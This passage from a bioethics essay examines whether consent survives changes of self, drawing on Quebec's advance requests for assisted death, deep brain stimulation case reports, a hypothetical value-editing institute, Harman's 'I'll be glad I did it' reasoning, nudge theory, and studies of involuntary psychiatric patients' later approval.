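Quebec has permitted advance requests for assisted death since 30 October 2024. The person making the request must have been diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity, according to the *Rapport annuel d'activités* (2025) of the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie, the province's oversight body. The person can name a trusted third party, who tells clinicians about the request and alerts them when the suffering it describes seems to have begun. Clinicians must check a register of requests when they learn that a patient with such an illness has lost capacity.

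Quebec gives the patient's later behaviour more weight than the Dutch court did. Clinicians must respect any sign that she refuses or resists, whatever she wrote earlier, as Magennis and Carlson (2026) explain in *Breaking down Bill C-41*. Clinicians may assess whether a movement is a refusal or only a normal response to a needle. Secretly sedating her to prevent resistance would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

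In the year to 31 March 2025, 6,268 people in Quebec had an assisted death of any kind, or 7.9% of all deaths. Advance requests had been possible for only the last five months of that period, so the total is a poor measure of how many people use them. The assisted deaths came an average of 44 days after the person signed the request, whereas an advance request may have to remain valid for years.

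Canada's Criminal Code still prohibited the advance requests for assisted dying that Quebec allowed. Quebec's prosecutors had issued instructions to reassure clinicians, but some clinicians were still unwilling to act for fear of prosecution, according to *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026) by the right-to-die group AQDMD. The federal government introduced Bill C-41 in October 2026 to remove the conflict. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that the bill would permit advance requests only in provinces with their own legislation on them. The bill passed second reading in the House of Commons on 17 November by 225 votes to 89, according to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026). Alberta and Saskatchewan don't intend to allow advance requests, according to *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests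 for MAiD* (2026). The bill also lacks Quebec's trusted third party and its duty to check the register, and Magennis and Carlson worry that clinicians will overlook some requests as a result.

### When the changed person can argue

Both legal systems deal with patients who can't properly reconsider what they wrote, which matters to the philosophical case too. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh argues against giving a patient's earlier preferences decisive weight. She treats dementia as a transformative experience, so people who dread it may be wrong about what it will be like. Wijsbek and Nys reply that someone who starts using a wheelchair can reflect and decide that life is better than she had feared, while a person with severe dementia has lost the abilities needed to do this.

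The philosopher Govert den Hartogh contrasts dementia with the conversion of Saul the persecutor into Paul the apostle. Paul revoked his old values, so nobody should judge his interests by them. A person with dementia has only lost awareness of her values, without revoking them, and den Hartogh thinks they still determine what is good for her.

On the first morning after her edit, Ada's old values haven't faded through illness, but she hasn't rejected them either. Wijsbek and Nys stress that Paul actively revoked his values and didn't just find himself with new ones, which is what happened to Ada. By den Hartogh's reasoning, her love of music might still count.

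By March, though, Ada may have thought about her old evenings and concluded that they were mostly a way of avoiding difficult work. She can read her directive, explain what she meant by it and say where she now thinks she was wrong. Mrs. Cornel could do none of this, and Arends discounted her answers because Mrs. Cornel didn't understand the questions. The institute can't discount Ada's answers for that reason.

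## Deep brain stimulation: when the altered and unaltered patient can both be asked

The devoted Ada can dispute the directive she wrote in January, but nobody can ask her earlier self to respond. With some patients who have electrodes in their brains, doctors can come closer to hearing from both the altered and the unaltered patient. They can change the patient's mood and judgment by adjusting a current, ask a question, then turn the current down and ask again.

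### A current with an off switch

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Its main psychiatric use is for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has resisted other treatments, and researchers are testing it for depression, anorexia and other conditions. Nobody knows exactly how it works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis: the current suppresses nearby neurons much as a surgical lesion would, except that the effect ends when the current stops.

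When deep brain stimulation is used to treat Parkinson's disease, changes in mood are usually a side effect. A common target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure with separate regions for movement, thought and emotion. These lie so close together that current meant for the movement region, to reduce a tremor for example, can reach the other two and make the patient elated or reckless.

When doctors switch the stimulator off, many of its effects on movement and mood fade within minutes or a few hours, so they can often compare the patient's answers with it on and off in the same day. Some psychiatric drugs, by contrast, take weeks to leave the body, and a surgical lesion is permanent.

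### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

The best-known case, reported from the Netherlands by Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), is that of a 62-year-old man who had received electrodes for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. He had become manic, with chaotic behaviour, grandiose ideas and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He could no longer make his own decisions. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

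No intermediate setting left him both lucid and able to move about. In a later account, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain that the margin for finding such a setting had narrowed as his disease progressed. He could now live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical review, his doctors concluded that he was competent to make this decision when the stimulation was off. He chose stimulation and the ward, and entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment, as he had wished.

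While competent, the patient authorized a condition in which he would be unable to consent to anything. He had already lived in that condition, so he did not face the problem Paul raises about choosing an experience one can't imagine. Doctors could also, at least in principle, lower the current a year later and ask whether he still consented.

The case supports Ada's edit less than it might seem to. The man accepted the mania because he wanted to be able to move, whereas Ada would be asking for the change of mind itself. Both his options were also bad. He gave his answer while suffering the symptoms that one option would relieve, which might have distorted his judgment, although it also meant he knew what being bedridden was like. He was competent in only one of his two states, so his doctors never had to choose between two considered answers. If he had demanded, once manic, that they switch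 the device off, they would have had something like a self-binding directive to enforce, but they would not have faced a patient who could calmly explain why she had changed her mind, as Ada does in June.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon sees a paradox in the man's choice, because he autonomously gave up the capacity to decide later whether to continue this treatment or accept others. Mill objected to selling oneself into slavery on similar grounds. But this man's doctors could restore his capacity by adjusting a device, whereas someone who buys a slave has no reason to let him reconsider.

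Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, thinks the case shows that respect for a patient's autonomy, by which she means mental competence, can differ from respect for their authenticity, or sense of living as themselves. She had already complained in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011) that the debate about stimulation neglected authenticity and alienation. She suggests that the man may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic when it was on and alienated when it was off. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. That seems right, and wanting to get out of bed explains his choice well enough. Kraemer's distinction is still useful, though, because the condition in which someone is best able to decide may not be the one in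 which they most want to live.

### A mania that outlasted the current

Switching off the device doesn't always return a patient to their earlier state. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2018 case report, describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease and a history of depression. He said that his depression and anxiety lifted the minute he opened his eyes after treatment. His wife was pleased too, because he had stopped sitting in front of the television and now spent his days fishing or with friends. He admitted to being more verbally aggressive, but thought it had always been in him. The couple strongly resisted further adjustments because he was afraid of becoming depressed again.

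Nine months after the operation, doctors activated a second contact on one electrode to treat his remaining symptoms. A week after he went home, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back to have the device adjusted. Police then stopped him for dangerous driving, and a psychiatric assessment found him floridly manic. He believed that his doctors were conspiring with senior police officers to damage his reputation, and he threatened to kill his wife.

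Doctors turned the device off. His Parkinson's symptoms returned immediately but the mania persisted, and he spent six weeks in hospital involuntarily, taking lithium and an antipsychotic. He and his family then asked the doctors to turn the device back on. The doctors gradually returned it to its earlier setting, and he regained his good mood without the mania. But he never accepted that stimulation had contributed to the episode, or that he had been psychiatrically unwell.

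His doctors knew of no earlier report of mania lasting so long after stimulation stopped, so this is probably rare. But what a patient says with the device off may not be the unaltered answer, since this man was still manic in the second week. Even after he recovered, he couldn't look back on his crisis and revise his plans as Jessica did. His request to restart the device still deserves some weight, because he could sensibly want his fishing trips back without accepting his doctors' explanation of what went wrong. He also made the request with the current off, could remember life before and after the operation, and had his family's agreement.

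### How often stimulation changes people

Both men are extreme cases, and researchers disagree about how far to generalize from them. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 77 works from 2014 to 2024 in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*. Of these, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar texts, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 were original articles with quantitative data. Critics cited in the review say that ethicists often rely on a handful of studies and mistake patients' difficulties in readjusting to ordinary life for personality changes. Disease progression, new doses of medication or an earlier psychiatric illness might also explain some of the changes.

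Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, worries about the opposite error, that researchers explored psychiatric effects more hesitantly than cognitive ones and largely attributed them to acute effects that soon wear off. He grants that the evidence is ambiguous and that large studies from experienced centres tend to find milder effects. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis and suicidal thoughts among the most common disorders after this operation, and concludes that doctors still understand them poorly. Stimulation can clearly alter mood and judgment, but it is unclear how often it lastingly alters personality.

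Part of the disagreement is over what should count in judging a change. Shaw and colleagues mention a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred the more "normal" self she had after treatment, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that divorce and widowhood also force people to revise their idea of who they are. They would ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This is a humane question, but the patient's answer may depend on whether the device is on.

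### The patient who gives two competent answers

Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, imagine a woman with anorexia who validly consents to stimulation. While it is on, she welcomes the change in her desires and tells her doctors that she wants more treatment. When it stops and the effects wear off, she is horrified by what happened and withdraws her consent. The example assumes that people with anorexia can be competent to make such decisions, which is controversial. If she is competent, assessing her capacity won't settle which answer to follow.

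Maslen and colleagues think her doctors would be too quick to favour the answer she gives under stimulation on the grounds that her horror comes from an illness that makes thinness seem supremely important. Psychiatrists use the high value she places on thinness to diagnose the illness, so calling that value pathological because it belongs to the diagnosis is circular. Maslen and colleagues are just as cautious about her enthusiasm, because if the current acts on brain regions involved in reward, she may keep choosing it without valuing what it does to her.

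They therefore refuse to say that either one is her true self, and advise doctors to look at how stable her preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation. This approach suits people with anorexia, who often describe shifting between wanting to gain weight and panicking at the thought. It would be easy to manipulate, though. If someone kept the woman stimulated for eleven months of the year, approval would look like her settled view. Ada's institute could do something similar, because it would control the schedule.

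Maslen and colleagues also distinguish several ways stimulation might treat anorexia, which is more helpful to Ada. It might make food more attractive, reduce the compulsion to diet, strengthen the patient's control over that compulsion, or relieve her anxiety. Strengthening her control lets the patient decide whether to resist the compulsion. Making food more attractive could set her appetite against her values if she still wanted above all to be thin, and one research team feared that weight gain without a change in body image could be a "psychological hell". If Ada's real trouble is that she can't concentrate after lunch, an edit that helped her concentrate when she chose to, so that she could finish by six, would be much easier to justify than one that made her devoted.

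### Pugh on reversibility

Doctors often describe deep brain stimulation as reversible. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) argues that only some of its effects are. Inserting electrodes can scar the brain, and some patients who had stimulation for more than four and a half years kept part of the benefit after it stopped, perhaps because their brains had reorganized. But many important effects, good and bad, depend on the current in the short term. Pugh calls these reversible in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning someone can control when they begin and end. A cold is temporary but not reversible in this sense, because nobody can choose when it ends.

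Pugh thinks this kind of reversibility supports autonomy. A patient who has part of her brain destroyed to treat an illness can't undo the decision, but a patient with a stimulator can find out how it affects her and then decide whether to continue. If she accepted the risk of a side effect and then finds she can't bear it, she can stop the stimulation. She can also experience a very unfamiliar state before committing herself to it, as the Dutch patient did.

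This argument works best if the patient controls the device and would still be willing to turn it off. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that patients can stop taking tablets or ignore a psychotherapist's advice, but largely depend on a doctor to change a stimulator's settings. The option to reverse a treatment, like Ada's backup, is also little help to someone who no longer wants to go back. Doctors could have changed the factory supervisor's settings, but the supervisor refused to attend the appointment.

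A Ulysses contract might fill this gap by letting others end the stimulation. Online Ethics, discussing a 2015 proposal for such contracts by Unterrainer and Oduncu, notes that it would still be hard to predict who will lose their autonomy and to decide when doctors or representatives should step in. Richter would allow advance instructions for someone in an untreatable manic state who can no longer decide. If only the patient's personality has changed, Richter thinks removing the device would be far too intrusive, even if the patient asked for it in advance. That counts against Ada's directive to restore, but not decisively, because an implant can be turned down for an afternoon without the surgery that removing it requires.

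### Five ways to handle a disagreement

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors routinely use the reversibility of stimulation when they ask patients with stimulators to consent to other treatment. They distinguish two effects. Stimulation can push a patient above or below the threshold for capacity, as it did with the Dutch patient. It can also change the decision of someone who has capacity either way. If a patient lacks capacity, doctors should try the opposite setting in case it helps. If a patient has capacity either way, doctors should offer to ask again with the device in the opposite setting.

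Their example of the second effect is an invented patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one meant to remove it. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she can't face the harder operation. With it off, she feels more confident and is willing to try. She fully understands both options in both states. Meier and D'Sa consider five strategies for deciding which answer to follow.

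1. Follow the answer she gives in her usual state. If Ruth's stimulator is normally on, she has the simpler operation. She will probably live with the result in the same state, so she is more likely to remain content with it. But if doctors later have to reduce the stimulation, she may regret the choice.
2. Follow her latest answer. The law already lets competent patients change their minds, and Ruth will have had the most time to think. Her second consultation was with the device off, so she has the harder operation. Had the appointments been the other way round, she would have had the simpler one.
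3. Follow her earliest answer. This would need a new legal mechanism, because an earlier decision doesn't bind a competent patient. It also relies on the answer she gave with the least time and information.
4. Show her the reasons she gave in the other state. Doctors record these word for word, change the setting, wait for the change to take effect, and ask her to decide again before showing her the record. This would probably reveal the most, but it takes a lot of time, and patients often can't tell which parts of their reasoning the current has influenced.
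5. Redesign the options until she makes the same choice in both states. This would be ideal if the surgeons could find such an option, but medicine may not offer one. Doctors could also secure agreement by removing so many options that Ruth no longer had a real choice.

Meier and D'Sa don't say which answer should prevail, since that would require taking a position on what makes a preference authentic. They allow that a patient's authentic preferences may sometimes be those she expresses under stimulation. If Ruth's two answers still differ after she has read both sets of reasons, she can't judge them from a neutral position, because her stimulator is always either on or off. A doctor could ask which answer fits her life story better, but few doctors know a patient well enough, and a relative who does may complicate the decision further.

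They add that a competent patient may refuse to have the device switched at all. They also think the method is less suitable when the stimulation treats a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off could bring back extreme distress or make the patient dangerous. Ada could also refuse, but the worry about psychiatric patients doesn't apply to her because she was healthy before her edit.

### Giving Ada a switch

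Suppose the institute could turn Ada's devotion on and off without scarring anything or erasing her memories, and could check that "off" restored her old values. After two weeks in each state, Ada would know from experience what she was choosing, as the Dutch patient did.

The institute could then look for answers that Ada gives both with and without the edit. Perhaps the devoted Ada finds that her work gets worse when she never rests, and both Adas want the edit gone. Or both might accept devotion for the six weeks before a deadline and free evenings for the rest of the year. Their agreement would be much better evidence than a yes from only one of them, provided the institute hadn't kept proposing arrangements until both accepted one.

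The edited and unedited patient may well disagree. Ada asks the institute to leave the edit off when it is off, but asks to stay devoted when it is on. Both versions of her are competent, remember the other life, and can repeat the other's arguments. An unedited copy would be no more neutral than the unedited Ada. Asking both shows that the answer depends on the edit, but it doesn't give either version authority over the other.

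Meier and D'Sa's first two strategies would let the institute choose which version of Ada to follow, because it decides which state is usual and when to ask last. The third favours the unedited Ada only because she came first. If the institute had created a devoted researcher and later given her a taste for music, the third strategy would favour her original devotion.

The unedited Ada's answer also shouldn't prevail just because her switch is off. The factory supervisor was unstimulated when he sat depressed in front of the television, and it would be odd to insist that he could speak for himself only in that condition. A better reason to distrust the devoted Ada's answer is that the institute wanted that answer and made the edit that produced it. This reason would be much weaker if Ada had designed the edit for her own purposes and nobody else gained from it.

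The devoted Ada may also refuse to let anyone switch off the edit to ask her again without it. The institute could reduce this problem by building the edit to work like a stimulator, which needs a continuous supply of current. Ada would agree to two weeks of devotion at a time. The edit would switch off every second Sunday and resume only if she renewed it that day while it was off. On the Saturday night, the devoted Ada might still ask to skip the Sunday, and refusing her would mean overriding a competent person. But she would have been devoted for only two weeks, so she would have less to lose than the woman who objects in June after five months.

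## Approval given after the edit

In every arrangement so far, somebody has asked Ada something before changing her. The institute's remaining option is to edit her without asking. It does this overnight, and in the morning she says she is glad and wishes it had done so years ago.

The institute could claim that her approval, which it had correctly predicted, was a good reason to make the edit, or that the approval is her consent, given late. These are different claims. If you can tell that your neighbour would be glad to have her hedge cut, you have a reason to offer, but you don't yet have her permission. And people sometimes give valid consent to things that nobody had a good reason to do, such as giving them an ugly tattoo.

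### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by predicting their own later approval. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could have gone to a film but realized she would be glad the next day if she worked on her paper instead. That seems a good way to decide. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than having a warm feeling.

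Harman suggests that such reasoning might rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should now prefer something to be true if you reasonably believe that you will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that you won't by then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Under a similar principle about beliefs, you treat your later self as an expert. If you knew that tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, you would be fairly confident of rain on Saturday, it would be odd not to be fairly confident already.

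The principle applies only to reasonable preferences. Harman imagines a drug that warps her perceptions, so that she makes terrible choices and seriously harms herself, but is happy with each choice as she makes it. She would be glad to have taken the drug, but her gladness would be no reason to take it. The case isn't a counterexample, because her gladness would be unreasonable.

Ada's edit differs from the drug because the drug makes Harman misperceive the world, while the devoted Ada perceives it accurately. She knows how many friends she has stopped seeing and who profits from her long hours. If her gladness is unreasonable, the fault must lie in her new values, but the institute will point out that many people acquire the same values naturally and nobody calls them unreasonable.

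The condition about being in a worse position to judge doesn't settle the matter either. Ada thinks today that someone indifferent to music would be a worse judge of how to spend an evening. After the edit, she will think that she used to be distracted and now sees what matters. Anyone applying the principle must first decide whether the edit would damage or improve her judgment, which is most of what they hoped to learn from her approval.

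### Reasonable gladness that gives no earlier reason

Harman thinks the principle is false anyway. In her counterexamples, people's later preferences are entirely reasonable. In one, the fourteen-year-old should wait to have a child, even though she would come to love the child and be glad she had it. In another, the parents of a deaf baby must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, twenty years later they will love a man whose deafness has shaped his friendships and character, and they won't wish he had turned out completely different. Harman thinks they would be right to feel this way, but that they should still choose the implant now, because deafness limits a person's possibilities more than it adds to them.

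Many deaf people would reject that last judgment, but the counterexample does not depend on it. If the principle were true, the parents would be obliged to prefer leaving their son deaf, so the counterexample requires only that they have no such obligation.

Harman argues that beliefs are always meant to be true, and the truth doesn't change from one day to the next, so a later belief can correct an earlier one. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom you love and what you have become. The parents can't yet love the particular man their baby may grow into, so they don't yet have the reason that would justify their later preference.

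Another of Harman's examples is closer to Ada's case. She imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being called lazy now, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those changes, so she would be glad she had joined. Harman denies that expecting to be glad is a good reason to join. If later gladness doesn't give her a reason to join when the change takes months of training, it is hard to see how it could give someone a reason to accept an overnight edit.

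None of this discredits ordinary predictions that one will be glad. Harman would be glad she stayed in to write because the paper would get better, and that was already a reason to stay in. Her gladness was a sign of that reason. She lists some facts that make the sign unreliable: the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from attachment to someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last fits the devoted Ada, who remembers the woman with the free evenings but may no longer identify with her.

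A fact that depends on an act can still justify the act. The disappearance of your headache depends on your taking an aspirin, and it is an excellent reason to take one. So the institute's argument doesn't fail merely because Ada's later gladness depends on the edit. Harman, who credits the philosopher Caspar Hare with pressing her on this objection, doubts it for a different reason, which is that some bad predictions of gladness may concern preferences that the person will have whatever she does. On her own account, the fault lies in gladness that doesn't indicate that the choice was the better one. The devoted Ada's gladness seems to have this fault, since she would be just as glad if the edit had been bad for her.

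### Making somebody else glad

Harman was deciding about her own evening, while the institute is deciding about Ada's. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, examines the version of this reasoning that parents use when they tell a child, "You'll be glad I did it." One of her examples, from the journalist A. J. Liebling, is an elderly clown from the Fratellini family who explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of that sort of thing.

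Suppose the father had foreseen his son's gratitude. Hardly anyone would think that this entitled him to break the boy's legs. (Howard gives part of the explanation in terms of adaptive preferences, since the injury also reduced what else the boy could become.)

She also discusses an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses something like shock treatment to make a patient give up a philosophical belief. Afterwards the patient sincerely accepts both her new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist defends the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. Howard objects that this explains what causes the patient's approval but doesn't justify the treatment.

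But she thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and the patient may have developed values since the treatment that give her independent reasons to approve of it. A girl whose parents made her learn the piano may come to love Schubert and defend the lessons by talking about Schubert. Unfortunately, the devoted Ada can defend her edit in the same way. If asked why she approves of it, she will talk about her results and the people they may help without mentioning the edit, and much of what she says will be true.

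Howard writes mainly about parents, so she can set aside whether the person deciding has the authority to do so. Parents can't avoid shaping a child's values, because the child doesn't have settled ones yet and somebody has to choose a school. Ada has had settled values for years and could have made the decision herself. Howard's partial defence of predicted gladness therefore gives the institute little support.

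Howard proposes comparing the two futures. You may act on someone's behalf if they would reasonably be glad that you did, and would reasonably have regretted it if you hadn't. Ada's case fails this test because, left unedited, she would go to a concert and regret nothing. She would approve of either future. Howard reaches the same result about the deaf child, but she doesn't conclude that the parents can't go wrong, only that they have to decide on other grounds.

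The institute could still pass, though, by making the unedited life worse, for example by cutting the running time of everyone who stops work at six. Ada might then really regret that it had left her alone. So the comparison works only if whoever wants to act hasn't arranged the regret.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments face a milder version of the problem when they use nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without taking away any options, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous in 2008, wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) spells out the test this implies. A nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, as much time as they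 need and no irrational biases. The government works out what the person would say, without having to ask them.

The test of later approval is easy to apply when people already know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a man with heart disease who wants to take his pills but forgets, and who is very glad that his doctor sends him reminders. The test is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover and likes it. If she had been enrolled in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one. Because she would approve of either plan, we can't use her approval to decide which one to make automatic.

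Sunstein is somewhat uneasy that a nudge could pass the test by changing what people like, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks the test is useful because it excludes nudges whose results people dislike. The test wouldn't restrain the institute even that much, because a competent edit would make the person like the result.

L. A. Paul and Sunstein considered this for transformative choices in 2019. As Pettigrew describes their objection, a government could nudge a contentedly childless man into adopting, and the nudge would pass the test because fatherhood had changed his values. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the test indeterminate for such decisions, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They think measures of welfare might settle the matter, though there are serious questions about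 whether such different lives can be compared.

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, make the stronger objection that relying on later assent permits manipulation. Their example is a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion that supposedly makes people take too much food. The researchers who proposed this argued that customers were just as satisfied. But other research suggests that people use plate size to judge what a normal portion is, so the smaller plates may have created a bias instead of removing one, and the customers' satisfaction is consistent with both explanations.

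Pettigrew also argues that the test should cover whether people are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the result, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Ada, for example, could wake up delighted with her devotion but furious that nobody had asked her first. To get her unqualified approval, the institute might also have to remove her objection to being edited without permission, which would be a second unauthorized edit.

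### Weighing the earlier and later selves

Requiring approval both before and after the edit would protect Ada, who would refuse beforehand, but Pettigrew shows that this test fails in another kind of case. Someone rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts a child, those ratings will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test, even though he could have stayed childless and kept a life that he rated at 120. Similarly, Ada might ask to be made devoted, still prefer devotion afterwards, and be miserable.

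Pettigrew instead adds up the weighted values of a person's different selves, the rule mentioned earlier as risky for Ada. For each life, he counts only the selves who would live it. In his example, the present self has a weight of ¾ and the later self ¼. Adopting then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12, or 99. Staying childless scores 120, because the man's values never change in that life, so the nudge is rightly ruled out.

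Suppose the pre-edit Ada rates the edited life 2 and the unedited life 10, and that the post-edit Ada would rate the edited life 12. Without the edit her values stay as they are, so the unedited life scores 10 whatever the weights. If the pre-edit self has weight w and the post-edit self has the rest, the edited life scores

2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w.

The edited life scores more than 10 only if w is below 0.2. It scores 4.5 at Pettigrew's weight of ¾ and 7 with equal weights. The devoted Ada's low opinion of free evenings doesn't enter the calculation, because nobody in the unedited life holds it.

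Pettigrew's test is much stricter than asking whether Ada is glad. It requires the result to favour the nudge both before and after, using the person's weights at each time. So even the devoted Ada would have to give her old self less than a fifth of the weight for the edit to pass. If she gave it a quarter, the edited life would score 9.5, and she would have to conclude that the institute should have left her alone, however much she was enjoying herself.

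### Who sets the weight

In Pettigrew's account, the person making the choice sets the weights, within limits. She should give some weight to every self whose values she doesn't find morally abhorrent, and perhaps more to those the decision will affect most. But she may give less to a future self in whom she doesn't recognize herself. Ada could therefore set w at 0.9 and refuse the edit.

She could also divide the weight equally among all her selves, but the result would then depend on how long she expects to run, which may be centuries. Suppose Ada has lived for 40 years, each year counts as one self, and all her earlier selves share her present ratings. Equal weights would bring w below 0.2 if she expected more than 160 years of devotion. An institute that favored the edit could therefore tip the result toward it by promising her a thousand years of devotion.

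Some people have never considered how much weight to give their future selves. Somebody else might set the weights for them and nudge them into a life with new values. One objection is that they would no longer shape their own ends. Pettigrew replies that nobody shapes their ends alone, and that on a common view it is enough to endorse them on reflection, as the man who adopted does. Pettigrew's own objection is that a government, or anyone else with great power over a person's life, oversteps if it forms that person's ends for them. The institute, which can switch Ada off, has more power over her than most governments have over anyone.

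Pettigrew would make an exception where there is strong evidence that the person would have set the weights that way herself. Governments have to rely on statistics for that evidence because they can't consult every citizen about every nudge. The institute doesn't have that excuse, because it can easily ask Ada.

Even if Ada sets w, the institute controls how highly the edited Ada rates her life. It could make that rating 40 instead of 12. The edited life would then score 40 − 38w, which exceeds 10 whenever w is below about 0.79, so the edit would win at Pettigrew's ¾. Unless Ada gives her future self no weight, a high enough rating will always make the edit win. Anyone who uses the method for edits should at least ignore ratings that the editor was free to choose.

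### Whether 12 is more than 10

The calculation also assumes that both Adas are using the same scale. If all the post-edit Ada's ratings doubled, she could still rank every option as before and accept the same risks for the same gains. But her 12 would become 24, and the calculation would favor the edit at any w below about 0.64. So something other than her choices has to determine the size of a unit.

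One could look for a preference that the edit doesn't change. If both Adas dislike toothache equally, the institute could ask each how many hours of it she would endure to keep her present way of life. The devoted Ada would probably endure more. That wouldn't show that she has the better life, since people will also suffer a great deal for things that have gone badly for them.

An example from Harman shows why. A woman can barely support her four children, and she knows that a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she doesn't have the child, she will be mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent. If she does, she will love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, so she would be much more strongly glad of the worse choice.

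Some comparisons between selves are easy. If an edit left Ada in constant terror, we could call her life worse without agreeing on a unit. But a difference as small as that between 10 and 12 means little without a shared scale, and even less when the institute has built one of the scales.

### The "thank you" theory

If the institute can't show that Ada's approval was a good reason for the edit, it might still argue that the approval counts as consent. The closest argument in medicine is that forced psychiatric treatment can be justified because patients who refuse it will often be grateful later that doctors overrode them. The American psychiatrist Alan Stone named this the "thank you" theory in the 1970s. Unlike Jessica, who had written down her wishes in advance, these patients may have signed nothing, so any approval comes only afterwards.

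Researchers have tried to find out how many patients approve afterwards. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) covered 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, interviewers asked patients to rate, from 0 to 10, whether it had been right to admit them. Of the 1,353 who answered, 62.6% gave a rating above 5. The figure was 57.7% among patients whom staff had forcibly medicated and 64.6% among the rest.

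The researchers had no answer from a third of the patients. The approval rate would have been 42% if all of those patients had disapproved and 75% if all had approved. Among involuntary patients generally, the true rate could lie outside that range. Only about half the patients at each centre were eligible for the study, and only 48% of those agreed to take part, which probably left out some of the angriest. Of those interviewed, 152 were still in hospital and may have been reluctant to criticize it.

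Other studies don't narrow the range much. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review by Katsakou and colleagues in which between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. In *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, Beck and Golowka (1988) questioned 104 state hospital patients, and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted that hospital would help them. Of these, 15, well under half, came to see it as helpful, even though patients who had done well were more likely to get a second interview.

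Outpatient commitment requires people to accept treatment while living at home. *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003) found that most participants under commitment did not endorse its benefits at the end of the study, although those who had done well were about twice as likely to do so as the others.

### Needing treatment and being grateful for it

Approval can mean several things, and the most useful study, *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999), asked about them separately. It interviewed 433 patients, some of them admitted voluntarily, within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. It reinterviewed 270 of the 433 (62%) within about two months of discharge, when they were under no legal compulsion to accept treatment.

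At admission, 64 of the patients with usable answers said they didn't need to be in hospital. Afterwards 33 of these, just over half, said they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 patients changed their minds in the other direction. But 61% of the involuntarily admitted patients who had denied needing hospital still denied it.

Gardner and colleagues found little sign of gratitude. Patients' ratings of how much others had coerced them and how fairly they had been treated hardly changed between the two interviews, and their feelings about being admitted hardly changed either. This also makes it unlikely that the former refusers changed their answers just because they were in a better mood, which should have improved the other ratings too.

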